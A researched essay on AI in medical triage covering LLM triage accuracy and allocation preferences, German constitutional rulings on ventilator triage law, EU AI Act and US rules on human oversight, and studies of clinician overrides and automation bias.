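Dstl, the UK defence laboratory, ran a similar trial in October 2025. The British medics who took part learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the trial's design but gives no results.

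Trust is weak evidence that the decisions are good. A medic who puts his own unit first will probably trust software that does the same, and a high alignment score would then mean that the software had copied his favouritism accurately. Whoever selects the medic is therefore making the value judgment. That selection would matter even more if nobody supervised individual decisions. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, one of the contractors, describes "human-off-the-loop delegation" as the focus of the phase that began in April 2025.

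### What language models choose by default

Studies of language models in triage mostly test how well they sort patients by urgency, a task for which experts can provide a reference answer. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compares the urgency levels that nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 gave 1,505 children at a hospital in Istanbul in 2025 with those given by paediatric specialists. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the specialists for 76% of the children, the nurses for 53% and Grok 3 for 47%. Grok 3 recognised 98% of the critically ill children, compared with 37% for the nurses, but it rated 36% of all the children as more urgent than the specialists did.

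Language models can triage patients much more accurately when they have access to local rules and records. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 emergency visits in Hong Kong. The model's accuracy rose from 54% to 80% when it could look up the city's triage guidelines and similar past cases.

Researchers have also changed a patient's social details while keeping the symptoms the same. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used this method in January 2026 to test OpenAI's consumer health tool, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. The tool recognised all 128 presentations of classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 33 of 64 presentations of a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, it failed to send the patient to an emergency department.

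In the urgent cases with one correct answer, the tool underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The rate was also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men, and it was 17.0% when the case didn't mention an obstacle to getting care and 14.3% when it did. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 35 errors the test could easily have missed a real effect. For race, the results are compatible with anything from half the odds of an error to more than seven times the odds. The test did not vary income.

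There is no reference answer for which of two patients should receive an organ they both need, so researchers compare models' choices with people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, to choose which patient should receive a kidney. The models usually agreed with people when every consideration favored the same patient, but often disagreed when the considerations conflicted.

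One test used the eight patients from the kidney exchange study. People generally put age before drinking, but not always. In the weights above, a 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has no other illness ranks ahead of a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient every time, while Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age. If a hospital relied on one of these models, its choice of supplier would decide whether age or drinking comes first, perhaps without the hospital knowing it.

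The models were also much more uniform than people. Across 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly, but most models hardly ever did.

A good protocol also treats identical cases identically, so uniformity alone is a poor objection. But officials can hear the disagreement before adopting a protocol, while a model's consistent answer doesn't show that people disagreed. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may rank patients differently, so a software update could change patients' priority without anyone deciding to.

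Training language models on human choices makes their choices more like people's. After training on 3,960 examples, Qwen 3 14B correctly predicted 77% of new choices, up from 58%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, and people can read its rules. The trained language models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. Training a model this way is another form of preference elicitation, so it has the same problem with unstable answers.

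### Whether an average can authorise a decision

Even if researchers overcame these problems and measured everyone's preferences perfectly, a critic could still say that the resulting average has no authority over patients. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rogowski and John that questions the moral basis of using elicited preferences in health care, because common ways of combining them may not produce fair or socially valuable results.

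1. Fitted weights describe what some people chose. A description of choices does not show that they were right, as the Maryland participants who ranked prisoners last make clear.
2. The people surveyed hold no office. Patients did not select them, cannot remove them and cannot demand their reasons. The participants in the kidney exchange study took about seven minutes on average, or 15 seconds a pair, and knew that the patients were fictional.
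3. The average can be a rule that hardly anyone accepts. Imagine that 45% of people care only about age, 45% only about drinking and 10% only about cancer. Between a young heavy drinker and an older light drinker, the two large groups cancel out. If the young patient has also had cancer, the older one wins by 55% to 45%. Cancer has decided the case, although nine in ten people thought it irrelevant.

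The reply to those who reject survey weights is that somebody's preferences will decide anyway. If a hospital rejects the weights and puts nothing in their place, the choice falls to whichever clinician is on duty, as it did with the long-term care bed in Minnesota. Nobody records that clinician's preferences, so nobody can test them for bias or notice that the next shift has different ones. Freedman and colleagues point out that committees often set the existing weights in kidney exchanges in an ad hoc and opaque way. Patients can at least read and dispute survey weights.

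Unlike a survey average, clinicians have a licence, know the patient and must answer for their decisions. This supports their authority over medical questions, but it does not obviously give them authority over whether a parent should come before a childless patient. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps much with that question.

The reply therefore succeeds as an argument against leaving the choice to unrecorded preferences, but it does not show that an average should decide. A hospital could instead have an accountable body decide, using the survey as evidence, as the lung committee did. Relying on a language model's default ranking is harder to justify than any of these options, because the model's preferences are as hidden as the clinician's and nobody chose them for this purpose.

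Such a body could also ask people to judge a rule by its results. The 289 participants chose between pairs of patients, but they never saw that their combined choices would give one group of patients nearly twice another's chance of a kidney. If they had, some might have accepted that result and others wanted to change their answers.

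## German triage rulings and legal duties of human oversight

Germany had no law on ventilator shortages when the pandemic began. Doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine. In 2020, nine people asked the Federal Constitutional Court to require parliament to legislate. Eight of them had physical impairments and needed assistance, and they feared that doctors would take this as a sign of a poor prognosis. They wanted a statute partly because people affected by a proposed law can try to influence the parliamentary debate, but they have no such opportunity with a medical association's guidance.

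### The 2021 ruling that parliament must act

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for these eight on 16 December 2021. Article 3 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the court reasoned that the state must also protect disabled people against discrimination by others, including doctors. Parliament can usually choose whether and how to do this, but it must act when lives are at stake and the people at risk cannot protect themselves. The court therefore found that Parliament had violated the constitution by passing no rules for triage.

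No complainant had been refused a bed, but the German judges ruled that a realistic risk was enough. In New York, the lack of an actual refusal weakened the suit by ventilator users. Most of the German judges' evidence came from the medical profession. The German Medical Association told them that intensive care decisions may involve "subjective elements" that carry a risk of discrimination, and DIVI warned that hospitals often allocate scarce resources ad hoc, without clear criteria.

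The judges had no objection to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, because this does not rate the worth of anyone's life. But ranking by long-term survival would regularly put people with shorter life expectancies last, and doctors might wrongly assume that a disability shortens life. DIVI's recommendations treated frailty as a sign of poor prospects and referred to a clinical frailty scale. As in the English dispute over NICE's guideline, the problem was that people who need daily help can score as frail whatever their chance of surviving. The judges did not reject scales altogether, since a scale can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent.

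They left parliament free to choose between setting criteria for allocation and protecting disabled people in some other way.

### What Section 5c allowed and banned

Parliament chose to set both criteria and a procedure. In December 2022 it added Section 5c to the Infection Protection Act, for shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. The Library of Congress' *Germany* summarises its main provisions:

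- **Criterion:** doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival.
- **Barred criteria:** they could not consider disability, age or degree of frailty.
- **Decision-makers:** two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- **Withdrawal:** they could not take treatment from one patient to give it to another.

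If the two doctors disagreed, they had to bring in a third and decide by majority, according to the legal publisher Alpmann Schmidt (2026). Other provisions covered documentation and supervision.

Doctors will estimate short-term survival, as the criterion requires, less accurately if they must ignore age, because SOFA scores alone miss much of the difference in survival between young and old patients, as the St Louis data showed. Parliament may have been right to accept less accurate estimates to protect older patients, but this was a value judgment, even though it appeared in a rule about medical prognosis.

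The ban on withdrawal led to a greater loss of life. A patient with a 10% chance of surviving could keep the last ventilator while a new patient who would have had a 70% chance with it died. The ban also meant that German doctors could compare patients only on arrival, when their condition predicts survival less well than it does two days later, as in the Bronx simulation. But a patient on a ventilator could rely on not losing it to someone with better odds, which matters most to people whose disabilities slow their recovery.

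### The 2025 order and what it left undecided

Fourteen doctors challenged Section 5c together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. The court decided the case on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November.

The doctors argued that Section 5c violated their freedom of conscience. This claim failed because they had described their work in intensive care generally, not particular treatment decisions. They also relied on occupational freedom, which Article 12 of the Basic Law protects. The judges agreed that this freedom includes a doctor's choice of treatment and that Section 5c restricted it.

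A restriction can still be lawful if its content is justified and the legislature that imposed it had the power to do so. The court found that the federal parliament lacked that power. The Basic Law leaves to the states whatever it does not assign to the federation, and none of the federation's powers covered Section 5c. The judges regarded the section as a way of coping with a pandemic's consequences rather than fighting the disease. Because the lack of federal power was enough to void the law, they did not examine whether its content was justified. Two of the eight justices dissented from the decision to strike it down.

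The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide that doctors' freedom outweighs the protection of disabled people, though the official notice could be read that way. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), gives only the formal result, that Section 5c is incompatible with Article 12 and void. *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), by the law firm Heuking, explains that limits on doctors' freedom can be constitutional in principle. If a state passed the same text, the court would have to consider the questions it avoided, including whether a legislature may ban withdrawal.

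The order took effect retroactively, so German law treats Section 5c as though it had never applied. Doctors may still not be free to reallocate ventilators, because the general criminal law on homicide covers them. Disabled people again lack the protection that the court found in 2021 parliament had failed to provide. The Library of Congress notes that the states could correct this by passing their own laws, or the federation could write protections into the contracts between doctors and patients, an approach the federal legislature explicitly rejected when it drafted Section 5c.

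### Reactions and the search for a legislator

The medical chamber in Bremen, where two of the complainants practised, welcomed the court's decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025). *Besser spät als nie* (Hessisches Ärzteblatt, 2025), an editorial in the journal of Hesse's medical chamber, also welcomed it but went further than the court, which had held only that the wrong legislature passed this law. The editorial argued that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case needs a medical assessment combined with ethics, humanity and responsibility.

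The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat), an alliance of disability organisations, called the decision a "fatal signal" in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025). It feared that protection would now depend on where a patient lives. Federal and state disability commissioners asked for quick and uniform state laws in a position paper published by the office of Bavaria's commissioner (Behindertenbeauftragter Bayern, 2025). They argued that the constitutional ban on discrimination limits doctors' occupational freedom.

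The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) set out its own proposals in April 2026 in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It wants to keep the ban on withdrawal and keep short-term survival as the only criterion. Hospitals would appoint trained representatives for disabled patients. Nurses would take part in decisions, as would doctors who are not treating the patient. The council also argues that doctors cannot settle the matter among themselves, because protection against discrimination is not a medical skill. This is a fairly good answer to the Hessian editorial, since clinical training does not teach doctors how much weight a chance of survival should have.

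The council demands, among other things, a ban on comparing survival chances when several patients each have a real chance of surviving. This would change the goal of allocation. Iris, whose muscular dystrophy lowers her chance to 45%, would have the same claim as Jack, whose chance is 60%. Under Section 5c, doctors could apparently prefer Jack. The council does not explain how they should choose between the two. A lottery would fit its principle, but fewer patients would be expected to survive, as already described.

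The states have moved slowly. Rissmann (2025), a member of Berlin's parliament, recalled in the written question *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* that the city's health department had declined to draft a triage law in 2022 because it believed only the federation could do so. After the court decided the opposite, the department promised to work on a joint rule with the other states but gave no date. A month later, in reply to a similar question from Wahlen (2025), *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, it added that all 16 states needed the same rules. Differences would be a particular problem in a surge, when hospitals transfer patients across state borders and a patient's legal protection could change on the way.

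In June 2026, four and a half years after the court told the legislature to act as soon as possible, the state health ministers agreed without opposing votes that Germany needs a statute that protects disabled patients and gives doctors legal certainty. The minutes of their conference, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), record that they also decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states' options are constitutional or a federal law is necessary. The opinion is also to propose wording and identify the minimum that a law must contain.

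### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates triage software but not the ethics of triage. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department clearly fits this category. A model that ranks patients for ventilators during a surge probably does too, although the Act does not mention shortages. Software for allocating donor organs fits less clearly, but it may count as high-risk for another reason, for example if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

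A developer can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a listed tool does only minor or preparatory work. This exception does not cover tools that profile people, and ranking individual patients by their health data would almost certainly count as profiling.

The Act defines AI by a system's ability to infer outputs from its inputs, and its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act would therefore not cover New York's colour codes even if a hospital programmed them into a computer, but a learned model that produced the same ranking would be high-risk. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is a hidden error in the model, but a patient who is refused treatment suffers the same harm in either case.

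Article 14 covers human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own evidence speaks against it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
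- stop it safely

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who can override the system but has to justify every override to a hostile manager would hardly meet that standard.

Article 14 of the Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar requirement for triage, so it is less demanding than Section 5c was about who confirms a ventilator decision.

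These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including triage systems, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules began to apply. Until the relevant date, a European hospital can use a triage model without meeting Article 14, though medical device and data protection law may still restrict it.

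### The American rule on decision support tools

The United States regulates the same software through discrimination law. In 2024 HHS issued *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that is separate from the disability regulation of the same year. One section covers "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. The definition includes both neural networks and SOFA tables on paper.

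The section prohibits hospitals that receive federal health funds from using such tools to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. In judging what is reasonable, HHS may consider the hospital's size and resources, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital used the tool as intended.

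A hospital can carry out its duty to search for problems and still miss an important one, SOFA's racial error. SOFA has no input for race, so a hospital that looks only for listed characteristics among a tool's inputs might pass over it. Adding age improves SOFA's predictions but also makes the tool subject to the search. The general ban on discrimination covers SOFA even without such an input, but a hospital that has checked only the inputs may not know that the tool has a problem.

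The general ban has applied since July 2024, and the duties to find and reduce risks since May 2025. In October 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. That section does not require a human to make or approve decisions. A hospital could satisfy it by replacing a biased input, without giving clinicians more power to override the result.

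### Does requiring a human settle what the human should do?

Suppose a model ranks Jack above Iris for the last ventilator, and its survival estimates of 60% and 45% are correct. The doctor overseeing it gives the ventilator to Iris. Whether this was a proper use of oversight depends on which law applies.

| Law | Who decides or oversees | What the law requires of the choice | May the doctor choose Iris? |
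|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5c (void) | Two experienced doctors, plus a third if they disagree | Only short-term survival counts | Probably not, if they accept the estimates |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A competent person able to override | No allocation goal | The article does not settle it |
| US decision-tool rule | Nobody in particular | No discrimination on listed grounds | Not settled |

Article 14 guarantees that the doctor can reverse the ranking, but it gives no standard for judging whether she should. Choosing Iris is an error if the hospital's goal is to save the most lives, but the doctor may have corrected the model if the hospital wants to give everyone with a real chance an equal claim. The Act's stated purpose for oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That purpose does not favour either patient, because both of their lives are at risk.

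Article 86 may come closer to the hospital's goal. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision, and Jack's family could reasonably argue that these include the reason for preferring Iris. The explanation would then reveal the standard the doctor used, but only after she had used it, and it would not prevent the next doctor from using a different one.

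Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, had a more basic objection to such mandates. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, because they often defer to poor recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame the person in charge when something goes wrong.

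A triage officer seems especially exposed to this kind of blame. She may have only minutes to judge a prediction based on thousands of earlier patients, and she will rarely learn what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. If she accepts a bad recommendation, the hospital can point out that she had the power to reject it.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) agrees that lawmakers often add a human without much thought, but argues that correcting errors is only one of several roles a person can have. Someone may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility or treat the affected person with dignity. A doctor who tells Jack's family that he will not get the ventilator does something valuable even if she never improves on the model's predictions. This answers the claim that oversight is useless when people are poor at catching errors, but not Green's worry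 about blame, since a person who takes responsibility for a choice she could not really assess is close to the scapegoat he describes.

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) distinguishes between cases where a human corrects a decision that an AI system has made or supported and cases where there is no valid decision until a human makes one. Section 5c was of the second kind, because the ventilator was not allocated until the doctors agreed. Green's evidence is strongest against relying on people to correct predictions, because analysts can compare their results with the model's. It is less relevant to whether a human should make the value judgment, which has no correct answer. But if that judgment were left to whichever doctor was on duty, Iris's chances would depend on who was working.

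Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. For triage, this would make the choice of goal public before a shortage, when Iris and Jack could both still object to it. It would also leave the overseer with a narrower, testable task, such as checking whether the patient's data are right and whether a disability has distorted the score.

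## What happens when clinicians override or replace a triage score

Green's proposal would leave the overseer a narrower task that researchers can test. They have tested versions of it mostly in ordinary emergency departments and simulations, where no one is denied a ventilator. The meaning of the results depends on why a clinician departs from a score.

Suppose again that a model gives Jack a 60% chance of surviving and Iris 45%, and the doctor gives Iris the ventilator. The doctor may know a fact that the model lacks. If Iris's muscular dystrophy has given her poor lung readings for years, the model may have treated an old condition as new damage, and her actual chance might be 65%. Iris would then come first under the hospital's own goal. Alternatively, the doctor may accept both estimates and choose Iris because she thinks everyone with a real chance has an equal claim, which replaces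 the hospital's value with her own.

A hospital can test the first kind of override by comparing the original and corrected predictions with what happened to patients. This test is only partly possible in a real shortage, because Jack dies without the ventilator and nobody learns whether he would have survived with it. For the second kind, data can show how often doctors make such choices, roughly how many lives are lost as a result, and which patients benefit. Neither the data nor Iris's survival can show whether the doctor was right to choose her.

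Some overrides fit neither description. A clinician with no new facts may misjudge a patient's chances or be influenced by prejudice. Staff can also have practical reasons, as when they skip patients on a list to place a kidney before it deteriorates.

### Nurses who saw the computer's rating

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States. It compares the 180 days before each department introduced an AI tool with the 180 days after.

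*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic analysis of the same departments, describes how the tool works. It estimates a patient's chances of critical care (a stay in intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and hospital admission, based on their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. It then uses fixed thresholds to convert these chances into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the level and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

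Before the tool was introduced, nurses recognised 78.8% of the patients who went on to need critical care. Afterwards they recognised 83.1%, even though they rated a smaller share of all patients as urgent (levels 1 and 2), down from 27.3% to 24.9%. The share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, which sent many more people to fast-track care.

The tool may not have caused all of these changes. The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, when waves of COVID-19 were changing who came to hospital, and emergency departments have seasonal patterns. Levin and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences between the two periods could explain some of the efficiency gains. The study also did not establish whether patients fared better after they left the emergency department.

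Taylor and colleagues then compared nurses with one another. Those who mostly agreed with the AI generally did better than the AI alone, and those who often disagreed did worse. The nurses who agreed more may have been better at triage to begin with, according to a passage quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), so the comparison doesn't show that the others should have overridden the tool less.

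Skill alone could produce this pattern. Suppose every patient is either urgent or not, and the AI is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, neither sees the AI's rating, and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. The first nurse will agree with the AI in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the second in 56%. The nurse who agrees more often outperforms the AI, while the other does worse than it, even though the AI influenced neither of them. Ordering the second nurse to agree more often might help her, but the size of the benefit cannot be estimated from this comparison.

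A hospital could measure the effect of the advice by showing the AI's rating for a random half of visits and hiding it for the rest. It would need to judge the overrides by examining the visits where a nurse saw a rating and rejected it, because a nurse with poor results overall may still be right most of the times she overrides the tool.

Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, funded the study and owns the tool, TriageGO. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that the company bought TriageGO and the firm that had formed around it. A companion paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), lists Beckman Coulter as an affiliation of three of the researchers. These ties are a good reason to want a randomised trial by people with no stake in the product.

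A Canadian study compared nurses' triage levels with the computer's for patients whose level the nurse had changed. At one large emergency department, software computed a level on Canada's five-level triage scale, and the nurse could revise it. According to Physician's Weekly, nurses did so for 19,566 of 229,744 patients, or 8.5%, usually to make the rating more urgent.

The patients whom nurses placed in the two least urgent levels had fewer hospital admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than those whom the computer placed there. The patients whom nurses placed in the two most urgent levels had these outcomes at least as often as those whom the computer placed there. The nurses' changes therefore moved sicker patients out of the groups that wait longest, which is consistent with nurses noticing things the software missed. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric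 trauma* likewise found that experienced nurses' changes to computed levels improved predictions for injured children.

The Canadian result has two weaknesses. First, a doctor who sees an urgent rating may be more willing to admit the patient or call intensive care, so the rating can help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. This is less of a problem when the outcome is death. Second, the comparison excludes the 210,178 patients whose scores nobody changed, so it cannot show how many wrong scores the nurses accepted.

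Nurses may have had more to correct in Canada because the Canadian software applied a triage scale, whereas the American tool used machine learning on local records. Some evidence suggests that nurses can add less to a good model. In a study of nearly 47,000 visits to hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system, nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted. Epocrates reports that the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it.

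On average, then, the nurses' impressions contained little useful information that the model lacked. But a fact that matters for one patient in 500 can barely affect an average, even when that patient's life depends on it. Admission is also a poor test of what nurses notice about the sickest patients, because hospitals admit many people who are in no danger of dying.

### Disagreement with ratings that clinicians never saw

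Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) compared nurses' ratings in 1.4 million emergency visits with the ratings a reconstructed triage rule would have given. The nurses never saw the rule's ratings, so the study measures disagreement, not override. A nurse who had seen the rule's rating might have followed it, or might have rejected it for a good reason.

The racial gaps were largest among patients the rule rated as lower risk, whose priority a nurse could raise. At most sites, the odds ratios for having priority raised were roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for Black and Hispanic patients compared with white patients. If nurses raised the priority of 20% of white patients in this group, an odds ratio of 0.75 would mean they raised it for about 16% of Black patients.

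Nurses may have been prejudiced, but they may also have seen signs of illness that the rule did not use. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that racism elsewhere in society also complicates such comparisons, because it affects access to health care. People who cannot get an appointment with a family doctor may come to an emergency department with milder chest pain than people who can. Two groups with the same recorded complaint would then differ in how ill they are. Giving nurses identical written cases avoids this problem, though nurses may behave differently when they know no patient is waiting.

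Later outcomes could also help test whether nurses left Black patients at a low priority because they could see that these patients were less ill. If these patients later needed intensive care more often than white patients left at the same priority, this supposed difference in illness would be a poor explanation for the gap.

Letting staff raise a patient's priority but never lower it can still disadvantage other patients, because moving one patient up a queue pushes others back. If staff raise Black patients' priority less often, those patients fall back in the queue even though nobody has lowered their scores.

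Clinicians also often disagree when they have the same facts. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* (Ramos, Perondi and colleagues, 2016), nine senior doctors in Brazil read descriptions of 40 patients for whom an intensive care bed had been requested. The doctors gave each patient a priority from 1 to 4 by intuition. They also answered four questions about the patient's needed treatment, other illnesses, ability to manage daily life and likely outcome. A computer used these answers to assign a priority, which the doctors did not see.

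Two doctors typically chose the same priority by intuition in 49% of cases. When the computer assigned priorities from their separate answers, the priorities matched in 64%. The remaining disagreement came from differences in their answers, and the doctors agreed least about the likely outcome. Germany's triage law, now void, required two doctors. At this level of agreement, they would often have needed a third.

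The doctors in this experiment had no patients to observe at the bedside, so they must have differed in their predictions or in what they thought should count. Ramos and colleagues also asked who should get the last intensive care bed. The doctors gave it to 84% of the patients whom the algorithm put in the top priority and to 17% of those in the lowest. A doctor who refused the bed to a top-priority patient might have expected the patient to die or might have thought that others had a better claim, and a yes-or-no answer does not show which.

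The algorithm was more consistent than the doctors, but that does not make it right. It gave priority 3 to patients whose chronic illness was under control if they needed help with most daily activities. NICE made the same mistake with its frailty scale, and doctors who departed from the algorithm in such cases may have been correcting an error.

### When clinicians accept bad advice

An override can protect patients only if clinicians notice when the advice is wrong, and automation bias makes them less likely to notice. Most experiments on this bias involve diagnosis, where a panel of experts can say which answers are correct.

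*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and put serious errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

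Doctors who were offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so the loss in those cases was presumably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so making its use optional did not prevent the harm.

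The trial does not isolate automation bias completely, because it had no group without AI. Doctors in the comparison group received good advice on the same difficult cases, which may have raised their scores, so part of the 14-point gap could come from that help rather than from automation bias. Because every participant had been trained, the trial also does not show that training is useless. But doctors still made serious mistakes after 20 hours of it, which matters to hospitals that expect a course to meet the EU's requirement of awareness about automation bias.

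Experiments that record a doctor's opinion before showing the AI's are better at separating these effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then saw AI advice and estimated again. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

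Figures can be much lower when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted an AI error that could have harmed a patient in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those assessments. If all 12 were among these, pathologists adopted a potentially harmful error in about one in ten of the cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital that reported only the 0.2% would learn more about how often its model is wrong than about how well its staff catch the errors.

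The experiment closest to intensive care took place in a simulation centre in London. Each of 38 intensive care doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. For each patient, they then saw a recommended dose that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written all the recommendations, and in two of the six cases the recommended dose was dangerously high or low. The doctors said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically.

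The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. This rises to 92% if we include cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. Junior doctors asked for such help more often than senior doctors did (65% against 25%). A researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted it.

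This result is fairly encouraging, but the doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In total, they stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones. In practice, unsafe advice should be much rarer than the study's one in three. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same share of each kind, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. Stopping safe advice doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, since the doctor's own dose may be just as good. But in a ventilator shortage, rejecting a correct ranking could mean giving the machine to a patient with a worse chance of survival.

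A wrong survival estimate is also harder to spot than a wrong dose. An intensive care doctor knows a drug's normal range and can see when a recommended dose falls far outside it. But if a model estimates Jack's chance of survival at 60% when it is really 40%, both numbers look plausible for a man on a ventilator, and either could be right whether he lives or dies.

Explanations seem to do little to protect clinicians from bad AI advice. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the London doctors looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but they spent no more time on its explanation and did not look back at the patient's chart significantly more. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

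Case-specific warnings have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, in which ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

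A similar warning could help a triage officer notice a doubtful prediction. It would work less well if all the models used the same incomplete record, because none of them would show that Iris's lung readings were normal for her. It would not help with a value judgment, because three models that all rank Jack first may be optimized for the same goal, which the hospital never chose.

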